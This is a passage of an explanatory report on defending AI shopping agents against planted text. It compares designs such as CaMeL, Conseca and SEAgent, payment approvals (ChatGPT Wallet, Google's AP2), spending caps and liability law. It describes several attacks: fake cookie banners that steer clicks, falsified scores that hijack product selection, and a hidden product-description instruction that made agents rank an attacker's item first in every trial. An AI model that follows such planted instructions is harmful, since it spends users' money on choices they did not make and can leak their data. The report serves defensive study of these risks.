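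Foerster and colleagues tried this version on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had solved. It solved 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% at least once in five attempts. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to shopping, since an agent can't place five orders and keep the best one. They left out CaMeL's policies, which were hard to apply because a click at a given point on the screen might buy a coffee or delete an account.

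They then showed how an attacker could exploit a plan without changing it, which they call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice. An advertiser can make a banner that looks like a cookie notice, so the quarantined model gives the banner's position and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught some simple banners but missed more elaborate ones. Asking a second model to confirm the click didn't reliably help either.

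### Rules around an ordinary agent

Two other designs let the acting model read everything but restrict its actions with fixed code. They need no special website interface and are easier to add to existing agents.

In Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a separate model writes a policy for each request, using only the request and other trusted information. The model never reads web pages or emails, so text planted in them can't loosen the policy. Ordinary code then checks each action the agent proposes against the policy and gives the agent a reason when it refuses one. For the coffee, a policy might allow an order of two bags for less than $30 to the user's saved home address, and forbid cancelling earlier orders.

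The researchers tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that prohibited all changes blocked every task. Another that prohibited only deletion allowed an average of 12.2 tasks but didn't stop the planted request to forward emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding whenever it wasn't part of the user's task. The trial was small and used a single planted message, so it is better evidence that the idea can work than of how often it does.

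Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. Their version also checks each action separately, so if one order for two bags at $24 satisfies the coffee policy, a second and third identical order do too. The policy could therefore miss the StakeBench attack in which a review leads the agent to order three times, unless it also counted orders.

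Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agent can't change. Their framework, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it touches, what it does, how sensitive the action is and whether its output is trustworthy. It also records how information moves between tools during a task. Once the agent has received unfiltered outside content, one rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something. On AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel and office work, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent.

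On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, and its false-alarm rate was 5.13% when a task needed three or more. But the rule would block every purchase like the coffee order, including legitimate ones, because the agent reads reviews, which are unfiltered outside content, and then tries to buy something, which is a sensitive action.

Both false alarms in the test came after the agent consulted Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted. Giving a marketplace the same label would let the order through, but also any planted reviews. The rule can also prompt the user instead of blocking the action, which makes SEAgent similar to SPIDES with its approvals.

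### A false review can still choose the coffee

Let S be the set of coffees that pass the program's fixed tests, and let v_i be the score of coffee i. The program buys

best = argmax v_i, for i in S,

which is the coffee in S with the highest score. An attacker who can only steer values may raise the score of one coffee or lower another's, but the purchase stays within S. If S contains ground coffees costing less than $30 for two bags, the attacker can't sell the user ten bags or an espresso machine. The attacker can still replace a good coffee at $24 with a stale one at $29.

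The limits of S are only as reliable as the values they depend on. If a quarantined model decides from the seller's description whether a coffee is ground, a dishonest seller may be able to get whole beans into S. Prices are safer because the marketplace calculates the total at checkout.

Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking and produced examples of it on GitLab. They suggest asking the same question about each candidate in parallel and treating several positive answers as a sign of tampering. This helps when only one item can be right, such as a particular software project, but it doesn't help much with an order for coffee, because a dozen products may fit the request without any tampering.

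The designers of these systems mostly treat false information as a separate problem. Jacob and colleagues say that misleading an agent is arguably distinct from prompt injection, though it can still do harm. Piet and colleagues call misinformation "an information integrity problem, not an agent security problem". Their argument is reasonable for ordinary fake reviews, because no arrangement of models can check a review against the coffee itself. It is less convincing when hidden text tells a quarantined model to rate a coffee 0 out of 10, because a human reader would never have followed that instruction. Piet and colleagues accept that such attacks remain possible, but reply that the damage is limited to the actions the user's request called for.

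The remaining damage matters in shopping because attacks on an agent's judgement of a product were among the most successful in StakeBench. But scoring each review separately limits a planted instruction to about as much influence as one dishonest review, and marketplaces already have reasons and methods to look for dishonest reviews.

### What these agents can no longer do

An agent can't plan some errands until it has read something. If the user says "do whatever my sister's email asks", the actions have to come from the email, so no program can include them beforehand. Piet and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit such tasks. A narrower request can still work, such as one where the email only names a coffee. The program can then pass that name to the shop's search box without letting it influence any other step.

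Separating the two parts also loses information from free text. A quarantined model can summarise buyers' complaints for the user, but the acting part can use only the answers it requested. If it asks only about complaints over taste, freshness, packaging and delivery, it won't receive a genuine warning about a recall. Nikolić and colleagues found that their agents on GitLab couldn't answer questions such as what new feature someone had requested. When the researchers let the quarantined model return text that the user had approved, the agents completed as many tasks as unprotected ones, but the protection then depended on the user noticing any malicious text.

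Fixed programs also handle surprises badly. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". A program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and try again. The coffee program would have similar trouble if the $12 coffee sold out before the program added it to the cart.

They propose three safe ways to handle an error. The program can stop and report it. The planner can write a new program using only trusted signals, such as an "out of stock" code and the user's answer to a question. If the user agrees, an ordinary agent can take over with fewer powers, for example permission to read but not to buy. Switching automatically would let an attacker cause an error on purpose and then attack the less protected agent.

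Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic about planning. They found that many tasks that seem to require constant observation are predictable enough for a good planner, and that results depended more on the planner than on the model reading the screen. Jacob and colleagues likewise expect stronger models to make their design work better. Better models should write better programs and ask better questions, but they can't recover a detail that the permitted answers leave out, so some of the loss in tasks like bug fixing is likely to remain.

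### The designs compared

The guarantees in this table hold only if the labels, interfaces and policies are correct. The costs were measured in different tests, so they can't be used as a ranking.

| Design | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed privilege separation, Jacob and colleagues | Converted text can't give the acting model an instruction | No measurable loss in shopping; bug fixing fell from 68.3% to 45.0% | Skewed scores; instructions in unconverted parts of the page |
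| Content masking, Nikolić and colleagues | Masked text can't add actions to the plan | 5% to 84% more per task; site labels | False answers that change which item the agent picks |
| Compile-and-execute, Piet and colleagues | Page content can't add actions to the program | A complete interface for each shop; no test yet of a working agent | False values; planted code in the interface |
| CaMeL, in the screen version by Foerster and colleagues | Screen content can't add actions to the plan | 28.4% of previously solved tasks completed on the first attempt | Fake buttons and notices; false values, since this version has no policies |
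| SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues | Untrusted content can't influence account actions without approval | 1.84 approvals per completed task; site labels | Unsafe requests that the user approves; some leaks within one site |
| Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian | The agent can't act outside the task's policy | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, compared with 14.0 | Harmful actions that the policy allows, including repeated orders |
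| SEAgent, Ji and colleagues | The agent can't complete a sequence that a rule forbids | Up to 5.13% false alarms in general tasks; blocks purchases based on reviews | Sequences that no rule covers; content wrongly labelled as trusted |

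## What the user approves and what the payment system checks

Some designs that separate reading from acting, such as SPIDES, still depend on the user's approval at the end. Commercial agents have asked users to approve purchases since Operator, and ChatGPT Wallet adds a check by the card network. Both checks happen after the model has read the pages and chosen what to buy.

### The human checks in Operator

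OpenAI trained Operator to request the user's confirmation before placing an order or finishing any other action with effects outside the browser, such as sending an email. A user who spots a mistake at that point can still stop the action.

Operator handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and card details. This keeps a password out of the model's context, so planted text can't make the model repeat it. But once the user has logged in, the agent can still misuse the session. The user also has to recognise fake login pages, like those that Guo and colleagues built. A user who assumes that the agent has found the right shop may check the address bar less carefully than one who typed the address.

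Operator also required users to supervise it on some sensitive sites, which OpenAI called watch mode. The agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. OpenAI's example was email, where a mistake could reveal private information. If watch mode applied to a shop, a user who typed the coffee request and went back to work would return to an unfinished order.

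Operator refused some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and share purchases. On an artificial set of high-risk tasks, it refused 94% of those it was supposed to refuse. A coffee order isn't risky enough for Operator to refuse, so its safety depends on the user's confirmation.

### How often Operator asked

OpenAI tested whether the model asks the user for confirmation before taking risky actions, using 607 tasks in 20 categories. On average, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. That average covers emails and deleted calendar events as well as purchases, so the rate for purchases alone may differ.

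The model that decides whether to ask for the user's approval also reads the reviews, so an attacker could plant a review meant to convince it that the user has already agreed. Software that withholds card details until the user approves provides a firmer check than training the model to ask, because a shop can't accept a payment without those details.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Let a be the share of wrong actions for which the agent asks, and c the share of those that the user notices and stops. Confirmations then prevent a share

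a × c

of the wrong actions. With a at 92%, c has to be about 98% to give a 90% reduction. If both of OpenAI's figures describe the same kinds of action, the estimate assumes that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. If they catch half, confirmations prevent only 46%.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Research on phone permissions gives reason to doubt that users are that attentive. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android phones showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

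A purchase is easier to understand than a phone permission, and people have more reason to look at a $24 payment screen, so the Android figures can't give a value for c in a coffee order. They do show that a user can press "accept" without understanding the request, and a record of the approval wouldn't show whether the user understood it.

Users may also read approval requests less carefully if nearly all of them are harmless. In the hypothetical example used earlier, an agent follows planted text in 0.2% of orders, or one in 500. Someone who orders coffee every week would see such an order about once in ten years. Ordinary mistakes are far more common, judging by Visa's shopping tests, and they give users a better reason to keep reading the requests.

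Some errors are also much easier to see than others. A user can see immediately that ten bags of coffee are too many, but needs to know their saved addresses to notice that the order is going to a former flat. To judge whether the agent picked a good coffee, the user would have to open the product pages and repeat much of the agent's work. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users accepted a seller's product much more often when the agent gave a personal reason for it, so an explanation on the approval screen could make an attack more effective.

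### ChatGPT Wallet step by step

ChatGPT Wallet makes approval a condition of payment. The user first adds a card, which takes place once, before any order. When the agent has found the $12 coffee and prepared an order for two bags, the purchase goes through these steps, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*:

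1. The user reviews the items, the total of $24 and the card that will pay.
2. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.
3. The card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
4. The agent pays with the token in the shop's existing checkout, and the charge goes to the real card.

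The network issues the token only after the user approves, so a planted review can't make the agent spend through the wallet while the user is away. This protection holds only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card already saved in the user's shop account.

The fingerprint check shows that the right person approved the request on the device, but not that they read it. A thief who has stolen the user's ChatGPT password but not their phone would have trouble passing the check, while a tired user looking at a misleading cart would pass it immediately.

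If an attacker breaks into the shop's systems and copies the payment details, they get a token instead of the real card number. What they can do with the token depends on its limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, describes a token that works once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. If the user approves a $24 charge and the token's maximum is $24, the shop can't raise the charge to $42. A token without a maximum wouldn't prevent the higher charge, although the approval record would help the user dispute it.

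The shop's fraud system may also mistake a legitimate order for a criminal's automated checkout and refuse it. Pogorelec points out that the payment can be rejected even though the tokens work with existing checkouts. OpenAI has published guidance asking businesses to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests so that a site can verify who operates it. The company is also working with payment providers and fraud-prevention firms, including Forter.

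By verifying a signature, a shop can confirm that a request comes from a ChatGPT agent, but it can't detect whether a review has misled the agent, because the agent signs its requests the same way either way.

### What an approval screen has to show

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has raised a scenario in which an agent's purchase includes a hidden item. For example, planted text could make the agent add a $5 bag of coffee filters to the order, raising the total from $24 to $29, which is still under $30. A user who saw only "Coffee order, $29" on the screen would have no reason to object.

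The screen therefore needs to list every item with its quantity and price. For the coffee order, it should also show the seller, the delivery address and whether the purchase is a subscription. ChatGPT Wallet's review covers the items, the total and the card. If the item list were complete, the user could spot the filters, but not an old delivery address.

The list the user approves is more reliable if fixed software copies it from the shop's cart record than if the model writes it. The planted text that led the model to add the filters could also lead it to leave them out of its summary. A dishonest shop could still supply a false record, but the user would then have evidence that the goods or the charge didn't match what they approved.

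The screen can also make comparison easier by showing the original request next to the cart and marking anything the user didn't ask for, such as the filters. Ordinary code can compare quantities and totals, but checking whether a particular bag is what the user meant by "ground coffee" would be harder.

### The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised an agent to buy. A digital signature works with a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and gives the other to anyone who needs to check the signature. For a mandate m, the signer's device computes

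s = Sign(private key, H(m)),

where H(m) is a short fingerprint of the mandate's contents. The seller uses the public key to check that s matches H(m). Changing even one digit of the total changes the fingerprint, and the check fails.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, describe three mandates. The coffee details here are invented.

| Mandate | What it contains for the coffee order | Who signs it | What a seller can verify |
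|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Two bags of ground coffee, under $30 in total including delivery | The user | The user authorised a purchase of this kind |
| Cart mandate | The $12 coffee, quantity two, free delivery to the home address, total $24 | The user; in Google's 2025 design, the merchant too | The user approved this exact cart, and nobody has changed it since |
| Payment mandate | Permission to pay the merchant $24 for this cart | The user | The user authorised the payment |

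The user states the request, and a shopping agent turns it into an intent mandate. The shopping agent asks the merchant's agent for products only after the user approves this mandate. After the user chooses a product and logs in, a third agent, the credentials provider, supplies the delivery and payment details. The merchant's agent calculates the final price, and the user approves the cart and then the payment. A fourth agent, which works for the merchant's payment processor, checks the signature and starts the transfer. It may also ask for a one-time passcode.

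The intent mandate has some protection because the shopping agent writes it before any seller's text arrives, much as Piet and colleagues have a model write its program before it reads a page. If a later cart contained ten bags, software could compare the two mandates and reject the order without using a model. This works best for details that the intent mandate states exactly, because software can't check a cart against a phrase like "good coffee".

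The agent can also misunderstand the request at this first step, for example by getting wrong whether the $30 covers one bag or both. If it writes down the wrong meaning and the user signs it, the signature is still valid and the seller can't discover the mistake.

A signature also covers everything in the signed record, whether or not the user saw it. If the hidden filters were in the cart but missing from the screen, the signature would still match. AP2 therefore depends on a complete and accurate display, as ChatGPT Wallet does.

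### Both systems applied to the coffee order

The table compares how the two systems handle several things that could go wrong. It assumes that the user has no other card saved with the shop.

| Problem | ChatGPT Wallet | Agent Payments Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the user's card number from the shop's records | The shop has the token, not the card number | Another AP2 purchase would need a new signature from the user |
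| The shop changes the total from $24 to $42 after approval | The payment fails if the token has a $24 maximum; otherwise the record supports a dispute | The changed cart no longer matches the signature |
| A review makes the agent put ten bags in the cart | The user can refuse | The user can refuse, and software can compare the cart with the intent mandate |
| The agent picks an old address | The user can refuse if the screen shows the address | The cart mandate includes delivery, so the user can refuse |
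| Planted text makes the agent choose a stale coffee at $29 | The order looks normal | The order looks normal, and every signature is valid |
| The agent has already given the user's phone number to a fake site | The approval comes too late | The signatures come too late |

Both systems are strongest against changes made after the user approves the purchase. Neither can show that the agent chose fairly among the available coffees, because the payment doesn't include the reasons for the choice. Stealthy parasitism of the kind seen in StakeBench therefore remains possible.

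Private data can be disclosed before the user approves even a legitimate purchase, because a total that includes delivery often depends on the address. In AP2, for example, the credentials provider retrieves the address before the user signs the cart.

An agent maker could reduce this exposure by also asking for the user's approval earlier, before the agent first sends the full address to a seller. A simple coffee order from a new shop would then need one more approval, though repeat orders there wouldn't need the extra one.

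### A small attack test on the Agent Payments Protocol

In January 2026, Debi and colleagues tested whether planted text could manipulate purchases under AP2 without breaking a signature. They built a working shopping system with the four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used invented data. In every trial, the user wanted new basketball shoes for outdoor use.

In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the shopping agent to rank the product first. The merchant had no access to signatures, card details or the payment system. The agent ranked the merchant's product first in all 10 trials with the instruction, whereas it never prioritized an irrelevant product in 10 trials without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as for a particular brand. In the other four,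 the product partly fit the request, so the effect of the attack was harder to distinguish from an ordinary choice.

In the second attack, a dishonest user, not a seller, tried to persuade the system to release other customers' stored data. The system exposed another account's data in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt to access such data in 3 more. In one failure, it accepted a false identity the user had typed and didn't check it again.

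| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | No irrelevant product prioritised |
| Instruction in a product description | 10 | Attacker's product ranked first in 10 |
| Dishonest user asks for others' data | 10 | Another account's data exposed in 2 |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and two out of ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. All the trials used one model, one request and attacks the researchers wrote by hand. Debi and colleagues call for larger tests with automatically generated attacks.

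The ranking result also doesn't show that a user would buy the product. The researchers counted success when the product came first in the list, but in a real order the user would still have to sign the cart. People looking for outdoor basketball shoes might reject an obviously wrong pair, but they would be less likely to reject a slightly worse one.

The data leak is a weaker reason to criticise the protocol. Ordinary code should decide which account someone may read, because it can compare the request with the logged-in user. In the test system, a model's judgement could affect that decision. A different AP2 system with a strict account check could avoid this attack. Debi and colleagues recommend that kind of check outside the model, along with filters on incoming content.

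A strict account check wouldn't help with the product ranking. Comparing the cart with the intent mandate could catch a wrong brand if the mandate specified a brand, but the user in the coffee order didn't name one.

### Approving every purchase or setting a spending cap

OpenAI currently asks users to approve each purchase, but in the announcement Steele quotes, it expects them to let agents buy on their own within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would approve these limits in advance, and there would be additional safeguards. AP2 can support a similar arrangement through an intent mandate, which the user signs before leaving the agent to shop.

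A cap limits the worst case. If the agent may spend up to p on each order, place up to n orders in a month and spend no more than C in total, the most it can spend is

min(n × p, C).

If the only limit is $30 per order, an agent can spend $90 by placing three orders. An additional monthly limit of $30 allows the $24 coffee order but blocks a second one in the same month.

| What the agent tries to buy | The user approves each purchase | Standing permission of $30 a month |
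|---|---|---|
| Ten bags at $12 each | Stopped if the user notices | Stopped |
| Two bags for $24, three times | The user sees three requests | The second and third orders fail |
| Two bags of stale coffee for $29 | Probably approved | Allowed |
| The right coffee, sent to an old address | Stopped if the screen shows the address and the user notices | Allowed, unless the permission fixes the address |

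For large or repeated purchases, a cap is more dependable than approval because it works even when nobody is checking. Approval helps more when an order stays within the limits but contains a visible mistake. It makes sense to combine the two, for example by letting the agent reorder a known coffee from one shop to one address without asking, but requiring the user's approval for any new product, seller or address.

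The payment system or other fixed software has to enforce the cap. If the cap is only in the model's instructions, planted text may cause the model to ignore it. The agent also shouldn't be able to raise its own cap, and changing it should require the same fingerprint check as the original permission.

Permission to buy anything in a category, such as groceries, would cover coffee but also many other things that a dishonest seller might want the agent to buy. A limit to one seller is tighter and also prevents payment to a shop that an attacker has set up, but the agent then can't find a better price elsewhere.

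Surveys suggest that most people want some limits on agents. In a survey reported by The Paypers, 44.3% of respondents would cap an agent's spending at €100 or less, and only 6% would allow more than €500. Only 13.9% would trust an agent to complete a purchase. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* cites figures from the payments company Worldpay showing that 31% of UK shoppers would let an agent shop for them, while 68% want full control over what it buys and 46% consider clear spending limits essential.

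These answers describe what people expect to want, and most respondents have probably never used a shopping agent. Worldpay also found that people were most open to routine purchases under $100. The coffee order is in that range, where a mistaken order costs little and a user may soon tire of approving each one.

### The banks' warning

Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping agents on 22 September 2026. They said their customers were enthusiastic about the technology, but warned that it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the banks' customers feared that agents might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to fraud,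 and didn't know whom to ask for help if something went wrong.

The banks warned in particular that agents may ask for card details and type them directly into websites, and that they may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. A token deals with the first risk if shops accept it. The second is harder to notice because the coffee may arrive on time, and the weaker protection only becomes apparent in a dispute.

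The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction and want more openness about how agents make decisions. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment.

Such a record would contain more than the approval in ChatGPT Wallet, but to explain why the agent chose the stale coffee, it would also have to include the pages the agent read. Keeping those pages would mean storing a lot of information about what people look at while shopping, and the banks also want stronger protection for customers' data.

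The banks have their own interests. They issue many of the cards that agents use and handle customers' complaints when a purchase goes wrong, so a record of who made the mistake could help them avoid paying for it. But users and honest sellers would benefit from the same evidence.

Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already moving ahead while the banks called for standards. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, writes that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing the risks of agents five days before the banks' report. They were also working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, on a shared protocol for identifying agents. These products show how the card networks approach the problem, though they came out too early to be a reply to the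 banks.

Identifying an agent lets a bank apply different fraud checks to the agent's payments, but it doesn't determine who pays when the agent makes a bad purchase. Mastercard acknowledges in *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold" when agents act for users.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues for open standards for proving that a person authorised an agent and set its limits. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. With a common standard, shops would not have to support a different method for every agent. Courts, card networks and companies would still have to decide what happens when the proof is valid but the purchase is bad.

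### Who bears the loss

Payment law mostly distinguishes between payments the customer authorised and payments they didn't. A purchase made by a manipulated agent doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the user gave the agent permission to shop, and may even have approved the purchase, but someone else influenced what it bought.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A user who approved the stale coffee with a fingerprint would have great difficulty showing that the purchase was unauthorised.

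The case is less clear if the agent had permission to spend $30 but ordered ten bags for $120. The user can argue that the agent exceeded its actual authority. The card issuer can reply that the order came through the user's account and appeared authorised to the shop, and that the user received the coffee. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated a shopping agent as the user's tool. That decision concerned a hacking law and doesn't govern card disputes, but an issuer could argue similarly that the user made the purchase.

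Debit cards fall under a different law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Under that law, a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank might argue that this rule applies to a user who gave debit-card details to an agent. This is one way that steering a user from a credit card to a debit card, as the banks warned, could reduce their protection.

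If the seller lied about the coffee, the user has a claim against the seller. US law sometimes lets a credit-card holder raise such a claim against the card issuer too. The purchase must generally have cost more than $50 and taken place in the holder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, so the $29 coffee wouldn't qualify. Card networks' dispute rules may give the user a better chance, especially if the goods didn't match the description.

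In the UK and the EU, a bank or card issuer generally has to refund an unauthorised payment. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear up to £35 (UK) or €50 (EU) of the loss, or more if they were grossly negligent. A payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the provider, and that consent can cover a series of payments. A standing permission for an agent could therefore count as consent to every purchase within its limits, including one the user didn't want. A record of a fingerprint check doesn't necessarily prove consent by itself, but it would be strong evidence if the user did press "approve".

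Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also lets British credit-card holders hold the issuer responsible for a seller's false statements or broken promises. It applies to items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so it would help with a misdescribed laptop but not a bag of coffee.

For small purchases, the right to cancel is more useful. Consumers in the UK and the EU can normally return goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. An unopened bag of coffee should usually qualify, though some perishable and sealed goods don't. The user doesn't have to prove that planted text misled the agent, but must notice the problem in time and may have to pay for the return. In Worldpay's survey, 58% of UK shoppers called the ability to cancel an agent's purchase within 24 hours essential, and the law already gives them longer for most goods. The United States has no general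 equivalent for online purchases, so users there depend mainly on the shop's return policy.

The UK had no binding rules specifically for liability in agent payments when the Payments Association wrote its 2026 report. The Competition and Markets Authority, the country's consumer regulator, had said in March that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. The financial regulator may not publish policy statements until 2027 or 2028. Even so, 41% of the 100 finance and risk managers the association surveyed at UK online retailers were very confident in the liability arrangements. They may be relying on their card contracts, which can assign losses between companies even where the law has no rules on agents.

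American Express introduced a purchase protection for agent orders in April 2026, which the Payments Association calls the first from a card scheme. Such protection could spare users from arguing about whether they authorised an agent's mistake. How much it helps depends on what counts as an agent's error. If an agent buys a worse coffee at an acceptable price, for example, the purchase is hard to classify under any definition.

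The agent maker may avoid the loss even though its model was misled. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds and disputed charges. If a reviewer planted the text and the user returns the coffee, an honest shop loses the sale and may have to write off the stock. The user could try to recover money from the agent maker under contract or consumer law, but few people would do that over $29.
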